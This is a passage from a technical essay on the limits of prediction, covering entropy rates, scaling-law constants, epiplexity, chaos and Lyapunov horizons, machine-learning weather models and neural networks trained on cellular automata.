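| The two-state machine described below | 0.68 bits | 0.15 bits | Infinitely many | 2.7 bits |

Coin tosses are completely unpredictable, but the predictor needs no memory for them because no past is more useful than another. In the third row, the predictor has to store a full bit (the last symbol) to get half a bit of information about the future.

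The last row is a special case of an example in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning* (Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2023). The machine has two hidden states, A and B. In A it always writes 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either writes 0 and stays or writes 1 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

An observer who sees a 1 knows that the machine is now in A. Each 0 after that makes it more likely that the machine has moved to B. After *n* zeros, the chance that the next symbol is 1 is *n*/(2(*n* + 1)), which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching one half without reaching it. Each value of *n* gives a different forecast, so each is a separate causal state. A model with finite memory can't distinguish them all, so it must give slightly wrong probabilities after some pasts.

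But a predictor that uses only the last three symbols has only about 0.0006 bits per symbol more uncertainty than one that uses the entire past. If it only has to name the more likely symbol, it loses nothing, because 0 is always the best guess. We therefore can't infer much about how well a finite model can do from the fact that perfect prediction needs unlimited memory.

How much finite memory limits prediction depends on how quickly *h*(*m*) approaches *h*. Marzen and colleagues discuss a source whose predictive information is infinite, and for which a predictor that uses *m* symbols has about 1.44/*m* bits of extra uncertainty. If the entropy rate is 0.72 bits, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 20 per cent for a predictor that uses the whole past. Any finite memory raises this minimum, but by less as the memory grows. The minimum is 22 per cent for a predictor that uses 37 symbols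 and 20.2 per cent for one that uses about 360.

### Networks measured against a known optimum

It is usually impossible to say how close a trained network comes to the best possible prediction, because nobody knows what the best is. Marzen and colleagues solved this by generating data from random machines whose best possible error they could calculate. They started each machine with 300 hidden states, of which about 80 per cent typically remained in use. In each state the machine writes 0 or 1 with randomly chosen probabilities, and the symbol determines the next state. The best predictor works out the current state and guesses the likelier symbol, so its error rate is

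*e*_min = Σ (probability of the state) × (probability of its less likely symbol)

For large machines, this error is close to 25 per cent. Their entropy rate is about 0.72 bits, for which Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 20 per cent.

Marzen and colleagues tested several networks on 100 of these machines. Some were reservoir computers, whose recurrent part is random and whose training adjusts only the output layer. A newer version used only the last ten symbols and the products of pairs of them. They also tested a 110-unit LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory. The LSTM did best, but even it made at least about 50 per cent more errors than the optimum, which means it was wrong at least about 37 per cent of the time instead of 25.

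Most of this shortfall is unavoidable for the model limited to ten symbols, because even 15 symbols are typically too few to identify the machine's state. The LSTM has no fixed window, so its errors must come from its size or its training.

I would not infer much about current language models from this experiment. The networks were small, and a random machine is unusually hard to learn because it is an arbitrary table of a few hundred states, with no pattern to make it easier to remember. The experiment does show that an error rate can be low compared with other methods and still be far from the best possible.

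### The constant term in scaling laws

Language models have a similar benchmark, but researchers can only estimate it. A model's loss is the average number of bits it would need to encode the next piece of text, given what came before. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as models get bigger and train on more data. The best-known form is

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. With unlimited *N* and *D*, only the constant *E* remains. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) reports that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced this form in 2022, interpreted *E* as the entropy of natural text.

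An exact identity supports this interpretation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as

loss = H(next token | context) + KL(true probabilities, model's probabilities)

The KL divergence is the number of extra bits the model needs because its probabilities are wrong. It is zero for a perfect model, which would still need the bits in H.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the constant by extrapolation at 0.593 bits per byte for models that see 512 bytes of context. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte. If the estimate is right, better models could reduce that loss by only about 7 per cent.

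The estimate of the constant *E* may be wrong, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The usual formula gave a substantial constant, while another, Farseer, gave one close to zero. Leaving the constant out distorts the rest of the fit. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), doing this for six language models changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two.

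The constant also depends on how much context the model sees. Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, suggested to him that uncertainty about that letter stops falling after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the experiment with four language models. On ordinary web text, the number of bits per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poetry, the number was higher and did seem to level off. Since a model's loss can only overestimate the uncertainty of the text, the true values may be lower. Nobody knows the entropy rate of English, and these results don't rule out zero.

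*E* does not limit what a model can do, whatever its value. Most of the uncertainty in a text is about which of many acceptable words the writer chose. A model that knew everything about mathematics still could not predict whether a proof begins with "suppose" or "let". A model that reached *E* would match the probabilities of human text perfectly, so it would predict the last line of a difficult calculation whenever the earlier lines determine it.

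A large improvement in ability can also produce only a small improvement in average loss. Suppose one byte in 10,000 is a digit that takes a hard calculation to find. A model that guesses has a loss of 3.3 bits on that digit, and a model that does the calculation has a loss of zero. Their average losses differ by 0.0003 bits per byte, less than a hundredth of the gap between Kimi-K2-Base and the estimated constant. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, which doesn't require predicting what a person would have written.

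The constant is a real limit when the task is to predict someone's choice. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* considers a company whose quality standard requires less uncertainty than a subjective task allows. A bigger model or more context won't meet the standard, and the company has to redefine the task so that a person makes the subjective part of the decision.

### Randomness that depends on the observer

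Shannon's entropy assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. If we pick a row of 64 cells at random and run Rule 30 on it, the starting row has 64 bits of entropy, and no later row can have more. Given the starting row, every later row has an entropy of zero. But someone who knows the starting row and can't run the rule may do no better than guess each cell. This connects irreducibility to information theory, because the observer has enough data to predict the later rows but not enough computing power.

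Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information in a way that takes the observer's limits into account. They consider every program *P* that can both generate data and calculate the probability of any given data within a time limit *T*. Each program offers a way to record the data *X*: first write down the program, then use its probabilities to encode *X*. The best program, *P**, is the one that makes the expected total as short as possible:

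*P** = the program that minimizes |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the program's length in bits, and E means the average over the data that the source might produce. The total has two parts:

- Epiplexity, S_T(*X*) = |*P**|, is the structure that the observer can extract.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P**(*X*)], is what still looks random after that.

A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every outcome. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very little of either. Both are high only when the data contain a lot of patterns and a lot of noise, as ordinary text does. Statistical complexity is also meant to separate structure from noise, but it doesn't account for how much time the predictor has to compute.

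Pseudorandom generators show why the time limit matters. Their output has little Shannon entropy, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it has close to the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use these definitions to resolve three conflicts between information theory and machine learning.

1. **A deterministic process cannot create information.** This is a theorem for Shannon entropy, and nearly the same holds for Kolmogorov complexity. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human from the rules and games against itself, and its network stores megabytes of what it learned. The rules determine good play, but working it out takes a vast amount of computation. For an observer who cannot do that computation, the results are new information.

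2. **The order of the data doesn't matter.** In Shannon's theory, learning *X* and then *Y* gives the same total information as learning *Y* and then *X*. For a limited observer, it can matter a great deal. Someone who sees two large primes can easily predict their product, but someone who sees the product first can't easily predict the primes. If suitable one-way functions exist, then the time-bounded entropy of the same data can depend on the order.

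3. **A model can only learn to match the process that produced its data.** A model that predicts data may need abilities that the process never used. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues.

In a test of the effect of order, some networks saw the moves of a chess game followed by the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order produced a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that saw the position first were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was winning.

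### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks. They measure the information a network absorbed during training, because the size of its stored weights would greatly overstate how much it has learned.

Their simpler method imagines two people who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes one training example with the network's current probabilities, and both then train their networks on it. They repeat this for every example, and end up with the same data and the same trained network. Subtracting the bits that the trained network would need for the data alone leaves an estimate for the network:

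|*P*| ≈ Σ (loss on example *i* when it arrived − final network's loss on example *i*)

The estimated epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens, then stays at 2. The area is a triangle of half a million bits. If the data set to be encoded has a billion tokens, its time-bounded entropy is about 2 billion bits. The constant term *E* in a scaling law has no effect on the area, because it raises the whole curve by the same amount.

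The subtraction isn't rigorous, since both totals are only upper bounds. A more careful method trains a second network, the student, on examples generated by the first, the teacher. The sender transmits only the difference between the two networks' probabilities at each step, so the code length is the sum of the KL divergences between them. This method gives an explicit code for the student, but takes 2 to 10 times as long to run. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, though both methods tend to rank data sets in the same order.

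For either method, Finzi and colleagues try networks of different sizes with different amounts of training, and for each computing budget they choose the combination that gives the shortest total code. Using networks with up to 160 million parameters, they found that text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was random detail. The higher epiplexity of text may help explain why training on it gives models more widely useful abilities than training on images, although high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

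### Training networks on cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers to predict cellular automata. In the main experiment, they gave the network a random row of 64 cells and trained it to predict the row 48 steps later. They used 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

| Rule | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to its final level | Low | Low |
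| 30 | Did not improve | As high as possible | None |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's previous colour. After 48 steps, each cell has the starting colour of the cell 48 places to its left. Rule 54 produces small structures that move and collide, so a network that learns how they behave can predict part of the outcome without simulating every step.

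Simulating Rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, and the program is only a few lines long. Evaluating a network with just a million parameters takes about 2 million operations per token. Any time limit that allows the network therefore also allows the simulator, which predicts every cell correctly, so the time-bounded entropy of the outcome should be close to zero under the formal definition. The experiment measured what a transformer still could not predict after training, which depends on the transformer and its training as much as on Rule 30. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture and one training method as a source of error. They expect such errors to be small in most cases, but for Rule 30 the error accounts for the entire result.

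With fewer steps, networks can learn Rule 30. When the rule ran for only 8 steps, a transformer predicted the final row from the starting row as well as Shannon entropy allows, but did consistently worse at predicting the starting row from the final row. Another experiment used 4 steps on 32 cells and hid the first *h* cells of the starting row. The network's loss eventually reached *h* bits per row, the best possible, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with *h*, as it would if the network had learned to try all 2^*h* possible values of the hidden cells and discard those that didn't fit. The process that generated the data does no such search, so the result supports the claim that a model can learn more than that process contains.

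A last experiment with Rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that produced the intermediate rows first. With little computation, predicting directly worked better, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the moving structures. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the total code length and the epiplexity both fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks had learned the rule itself and were running it. If so, the networks with less computation had relied on detailed knowledge of the moving structures because they couldn't do enough computation to run the rule.

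If the past contains too little information about the future, no AI system can predict better than the entropy rate allows, and the only remedies are other data or a less demanding question. If the future follows from the past by a long computation, the apparent randomness depends on the predictor, and more steps or a better method may remove it. We can't always tell these cases apart from the data alone, because the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks just like coin tosses. Many physical systems combine the two problems, because their rules may be well known while measurements of their starting state have only a few correct digits. The rate at which errors grow determines how far ahead anyone can predict from those digits.

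## Estimating how fast errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows on average by the same factor in every unit of time. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time *t* it is

δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size Δ that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(*t*) equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

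horizon = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If instruments measure the starting state to one part in 1,000 and the forecaster can tolerate an error of one part in 10, the tolerable error is 100 times the initial error, and the horizon is ln 100, or 4.6, Lyapunov times. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only ln 1,000, or 6.9, Lyapunov times.

If measurements become a thousand times more precise, errors can double about ten more times before the forecast fails, and how long that takes depends on the system. Wolfram cites calculations in which errors in the planets' orbits double every few million years, so the better measurements would extend the forecast by tens of millions of years. If errors double every day, the same improvement adds about ten days.

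The formula assumes the forecaster knows the system's rule exactly. A flawed rule continually adds new errors, which shortens the horizon.

### A formula that runs out of digits

The doubling map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. It has an exact formula:

*x*ₙ = 2ⁿ*x*₀ modulo 1

If *x*₀ is exactly 1/7, the sequence repeats 2/7, 4/7, 1/7. One million leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the millionth value is 2/7. The doubling map is therefore not computationally irreducible.

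The doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, is chaotic. In binary, each step moves all the digits one place to the left and deletes the first. Wolfram explains chaos in the same way, saying that a tiny change affects digits far to the right, which move left until they matter. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits of *x*₀ can tell which half of the interval the number will be in at every step up to the 19th, but not at the 20th. The error doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov time is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 steps.

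An ordinary computer program stores about 53 binary digits of each number, so after 50-odd steps most starting numbers have become exactly zero.

The only way to forecast the doubling map further ahead is to measure the starting number more precisely, whereas forecasting Rule 30 further requires a faster computer or a better method.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) applies the same reasoning to a ball bouncing between three round disks. The disks each have a radius of *R* = 2 cm, and the gaps between them are *L* = 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces without losing speed. To find how fast an error grows, he follows two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *db* apart.

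1. The balls hit the disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least *db*/*R*.
2. Reflection doubles this angle, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2*db*/*R*.
3. The balls travel at least a distance *L* to the next disk, so they arrive there at least (2*L*/*R*)*db* apart.

With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹² in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. One ball could then hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about four bounces.

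Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, even in principle, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from locating it more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit is too strict for such a heavy object. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and velocity can both be fixed, but this limit weakens as mass increases. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the smallest combined error on the way to the next disk is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 17 million times smaller than an atom's width. Even this much smaller error extends the horizon by only ten bounces, to about 22, so Heninger's main point still holds.

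Real tables are much less predictable than either figure implies. Wolfram estimates that after at most ten or so collisions, outside disturbances matter as much as the details of the starting position.

### Why the three-body problem is hard

Two bodies that attract each other by gravity follow simple curves such as ellipses. Nobody has a practical formula for the motion of three bodies. In 1912 Karl Sundman found an infinite series for the solution, but Wolfram notes that it converges exceptionally slowly.

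In his 2024 essay, Wolfram described training a neural network on sample solutions and using it to predict whole trajectories from new starting conditions. The network did fairly well on simple trajectories and worse on complicated ones. He took this as evidence of computational irreducibility, and wrote that sensitivity to the starting conditions is "not the primary issue here".

His experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) describes how small disturbances grow exponentially when the third body comes closer to the other two. Close approaches also make a trajectory complicated, so the hardest cases for a network are likely to be the most sensitive to small disturbances too.

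A network can also fail on a process that has a formula. For example, a network might be trained on a million examples from the doubling map, each giving a starting number and its value 30 steps later. As the starting number goes from 0 to 1, the later value climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back about a billion times. About a thousand of these climbs would fall between one example and the next, so a network that filled in the gaps smoothly would do no better than guessing, and its failure would not be evidence of irreducibility.

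Wolfram's earlier example in *A New Kind of Science* also points to sensitivity to initial conditions. A planet of negligible mass moves up and down through the plane in which two stars orbit each other. Changing its starting position by one part in a hundred million gives an almost completely different path within 50 revolutions of the stars. By the horizon formula, the Lyapunov time is at most about 2.7 revolutions.

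Wolfram also cites a result by Kirill Sitnikov and Vladimir Alekseev showing that the times between the planet's crossings of the plane, rounded down to whole revolutions, can follow any chosen sequence. This requires only that none of the times is too short and that the planet starts in the right way. Someone could therefore encode a long series of coin tosses in the starting position, and the motion would reveal it piece by piece, much as the doubling map reveals binary digits.

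Wolfram may still be right that, when the starting state is known exactly, the only general way to predict the motion is to follow it step by step. But he only suspects that the problem is irreducible and that three bodies could carry out any computation. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025) lists whether three or more bodies could do so as an open question.

In the closest result, *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, Miranda and Ramos (2025) prove that for any computer program there is a flat billiard table with fixed walls on which the path of a single ball carries out the program. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such table and starting state, whether the ball's path will eventually repeat. They regard this as an obstacle to prediction separate from chaos, and suggest by analogy that it may also arise when bodies in space pass close to one another.

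However, the walls of these tables need infinitely many tiny wiggles, and the ball's exact starting position has to encode the program's data. On a table one metre wide, a position accurate to an atom's width contains about 33 binary digits, so a real ball would run out of accurate digits long before undecidability became a concern. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) raises a similar caution about an undecidable question in gravitation. The proof supplies the starting positions as endless sequences of approximations, and with such inputs, a sudden jump in the answer is enough to make it uncomputable.

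When starting positions are measured, sensitivity to small errors usually limits prediction before computation does. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) studies a case with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1681. It takes the starting uncertainty to be the Planck length, the scale below which distance may have no physical meaning. The calculation's unit of length is the diameter of the Milky Way, and the Planck length is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of that. The error grows to the diameter of the galaxy after 128 Lyapunov times, or about 760 units of time. A program that keeps enough digits can follow the equations that far, so the limit comes from the uncertainty in the starting positions.

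In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated three-body systems that start from rest. They concluded that for up to 5 per cent of triples of massive black holes with no overall rotation, a simulation would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length to run forwards and then back to its starting point.

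### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

The horizon formula implies that a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring more accurately. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not hold for the atmosphere, where motion occurs on many scales at once, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide. Errors grow fastest in the smallest eddies, then spread to larger ones.

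In a simple model of turbulence, an eddy of size *L* turns over in a time proportional to *L*^(2/3), so halving the size multiplies the time by 0.63. Suppose that errors take five days to spread from systems half the size of the largest ones to the largest. The step before that takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. Even with infinitely many steps, the total is finite:

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

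The five days are an illustration, but the pattern holds for any figure. Each time observers halve the size of the smallest eddy they can measure, they gain less forecast time than the time before, and in this example the total never exceeds 13.5 days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. If every step took the same time, the sum would have no limit and the ordinary formula would apply.

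In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather, as he later acknowledged.

Estimates from newer models are a little higher. One study found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In models detailed enough to simulate storms directly, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

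### Weather networks without the butterfly effect

Neural networks such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learn from about 40 years of past weather, reconstructed from observations. They take the state of the atmosphere at one time, predict its state some hours later, and use that prediction as the input for the next step. They beat the best physics-based models on many standard scores. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own network operationally in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures.

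Those gains do not challenge a two-week limit. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangu-Weather meets this standard for 9.3 days when forecasting the large-scale pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere.

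Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. In a physics-based model, very small differences between two starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further extends the useful forecast only a little. In Pangu-Weather, the differences doubled about once a day, however small they were. Selz and Craig later found the same deficiency in networks of very different designs.

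Selz and Craig's result is compatible with Lorenz's limit, because the absence of fast growth of small errors in a network doesn't show that the atmosphere lacks it. The result does give a reason not to use such networks to estimate the limit, since Pangu-Weather would lead us to conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to the training data, which have been coarse-grained and so lack the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using 12 networks with the same design. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not reproduce the rapid error growth, and its Lyapunov exponent was about 8 times too small. A network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth and roughly the right exponent, but the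 first network's forecasts of the slow variables were about 7 times more accurate.

The first network learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without tracking the fast variables, so it did not magnify errors in them.

They found a similar pattern with the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time had useful skill for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version had it for only 2.0 days, and tiny errors grew much faster in it. I would give this comparison less weight, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step can add new error. It also produced more small-scale variation than the real data contain.

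Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict past weather from present weather, and its predictions had useful skill up to 6.5 days back. Running the equations of the atmosphere backwards should fail quickly, because friction and mixing erase differences that a backward calculation would have to recreate. The network's success suggests it learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

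### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim made the most direct case against the two-week limit in a 2025 study. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with what happened, and used the errors to adjust the starting state. After many rounds, the average error at ten days had fallen by 86 per cent, and every case had improved. In 61 cases that they adjusted with higher numerical precision, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

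They argued that such starting states could hardly exist if the atmosphere were unpredictable beyond two weeks. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in weather analyses. On average, they strengthened the circulation that carries air between the tropics and subtropics, which makes physical sense because other evidence suggests the original data underestimate that circulation.

But the method can't produce forecasts, because it requires data from the period being forecast. Chaos also makes this kind of adjustment unusually effective, because small changes at the start have large effects later. Someone who knows how the weather turned out can therefore steer the model to that outcome with small corrections. The corrections must be extremely fine, which is why Vonich and Hakim needed more digits to go beyond 14 days. If errors double every day, extending a ten-day forecast by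 17 days requires a starting error about 130,000 times smaller.

Starting Pangu-Weather from the same states reduced its error by only 21 per cent at four days, when the improvement was greatest, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Many of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws.

A follow-up weakens the case further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's parameters separately for each of 36 dates. Changing about 90,000 parameters reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent, and changing only 1,536 reduced it by 71 per cent. If a slightly different model can match the later weather about as well from the original start, a good match from an adjusted start isn't good evidence that the adjusted start is closer to the truth.

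They then tested changes to the starting state on Pangu-Weather as well, and accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. GraphCast's gain from the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Part of the original improvement probably came from a better starting state, although both models could share the same errors.

In a final experiment, adjusting GraphCast separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error further. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes them less certain of their earlier interpretation, because they can't distinguish meaningful corrections from overfitting. The 30-day result is compatible with a longer limit for large-scale weather, but it is no longer strong evidence for one.

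### Why statistics outlast paths

In 2023 William Gilpin reported that large general forecasting networks, trained on the simulated chaotic system they were predicting, could stay accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows by a factor of about 26 billion in that time, so such results need long, almost noise-free records. Even a perfect model that stores numbers to 53 binary digits would lose the true path completely after about 37 Lyapunov times.

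Pretrained models have a harder task, because they see only a short stretch of a system they have never trained on. In 2024, Yuanzhao Zhang and Gilpin tested Chronos, a network that Amazon trained on many kinds of time series, on 135 chaotic systems. Its forecasts were competitive with those of networks trained on each system, especially when data were scarce. Even after its predicted path had diverged from the true one, Chronos could still reproduce the overall shape and statistics of the motion.

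The doubling map shows why this is possible. From almost every starting number, the values fall in the lower half of the interval half the time, so an error in the start does not affect that proportion. A forecaster who knows the starting number to 20 binary digits can't say where the value will be at step 1,000, but can give the correct odds that it will be in the lower half. A small error in the rule also quickly makes the predicted path wrong, but in many systems it changes the long-run proportions only slightly.

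A network doesn't automatically get the statistics right. GraphCast becomes unstable in forecasts longer than about 45 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also point out that simplified models trained on only some of a system's variables have failed to predict how the system responds when outside conditions change, which is the prediction people want from a climate model.

Well within the horizon, chaos does not prevent prediction, and a better model may improve the answer a great deal. Close to the horizon, better measurements and better models both help, but predicting one Lyapunov time further requires reducing the remaining error by another factor of 2.72. Beyond the horizon, no AI system can predict the path from the same measurements, and it can at most give well-judged probabilities.

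## Testing the limit on trained networks

In his 2024 essay, Wolfram tested whether a neural network could predict how a cellular automaton would evolve. He trained a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton's evolution, each 64 cells wide. The network was convolutional, so each unit received only a small patch of its input. It was given a block of 64 steps and had to continue the pattern. It did so correctly where the behaviour was simple, but when the behaviour was complicated it was often "vaguely right" and missed the details.

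A program can get every cell by running the rule. Wolfram tested whether a network could get the answer with less work, and the result was what he expected from computational irreducibility. More training helped, but he doubted that it would help much further. The network's error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training, so he could not rule out more drops.

A network can fail at this for reasons that have nothing to do with irreducibility, because predicting an automaton can involve three different tasks:

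| Task | What the network has to do | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Work out the rule's table from examples | Too little data, or training that doesn't find the rule |
| Running | Apply the table once for every step | Too few layers or passes, or errors that build up |
| Skipping | Get a later row with much less work than running the rule | No shortcut exists, or training didn't find it |

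A trained network's failure bears on irreducibility only when the task is to predict a later state without computing the steps in between. Failure to learn a rule or run it step by step doesn't, because an irreducible system can still have a rule that is easy to learn and run. The cellular automaton Rule 30, for example, may well be irreducible, yet a child can learn its table and run it on squared paper.

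### Learning the rule

Early experiments used the Game of Life, in which a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, trained small convolutional networks to predict the game one to five steps ahead. A network with 2*n* + 1 layers can compute *n* steps, but networks of this minimum size rarely learned to do so, and networks needed many more parameters to learn the task reliably. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, never got a minimal network to learn three or more steps. They thought the game's unpredictability was the likely reason.

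That explanation is hard to accept for three steps, because a cell's state three steps later depends on only a square of 49 cells and takes 35 cell updates to work out. The shape of the rule is a more likely cause. A cell will be dead at the next step if it has fewer than two live neighbours, may be alive if it has two or three, and will be dead if it has more. The output of a standard unit can only rise or only fall as the number of live neighbours increases, so the network must combine several units in just the right way. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that a single step becomes much easier to learn with polynomial units, whose output can rise and then fall.

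Transformers can learn a new rule from a few rows of its pattern, with no further training. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on cell-by-cell patterns from many automata. They then gave each transformer the first rows of a pattern whose rule was absent from its training data, and had it generate the rest. At least 99.99 per cent of the cells were correct, both for the simplest kind of automaton and for versions with three colours or a two-dimensional grid. The unfamiliar rules included Rule 110.

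The first layer collects the colours of the cells that determine the next one. The second finds earlier places where the same combination occurred, and the network copies the colour that followed. When Kazemian and colleagues blocked attention to those cells, accuracy fell, while blocking the same number of random cells made little difference. They chose the opening rows so that every combination appeared at least once, which meant the transformer always had an earlier example to copy.

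A two-layer transformer almost certainly can't predict Rule 110 in a single pass for every number of steps, but these transformers make one pass per cell and read back what they have written. They learn the rule and compute every step.

### An entry missing from the training data

Copying a precedent doesn't work for a table entry that has none. Gray (2026) studied this case in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, using Rule 150, which makes a cell black if an odd number of the three old cells were black. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict four successive rows from random starting rows of 101 cells. During training, Gray didn't score the network's answer wherever one chosen combination of three cells occurred, so the network never received direct feedback on that entry.

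If the network gives the missing entry the wrong colour on one row, some of the cells below come out wrong on the next row, and training does penalize those errors. In a separate calculation, determining the missing colour always took exactly two predicted rows.

A predictor that relies on similarity will tend to get the entry wrong. Suppose the missing combination is 111, which gives black. The three most similar combinations, 110, 101 and 011, all give white. The next three, 100, 010 and 001, give black, and the least similar, 000, gives white. If a closer combination counts for at least as much as a more distant one, the three closest votes for white at least cancel the three for black, and 000 adds a fourth vote for white. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

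The transformers often found the right colour, but success depended heavily on the conditions:

| Rule | Entries hidden | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150 | 1 of 8 | 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, only the six entries that had always failed | 1 of 8 | 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Rule 30 | 1 of 8 | 50 passes | 41 of 80 |
| A rule that looks at five cells | 8 of 32 | 50 passes | 10 of 10 |
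| The same five-cell rule | 8 of 32 | Predictions rounded to black or white between rows | 1 of 10 |
| The same five-cell rule | 8 of 32 | Only one row predicted | 0 of 10 |

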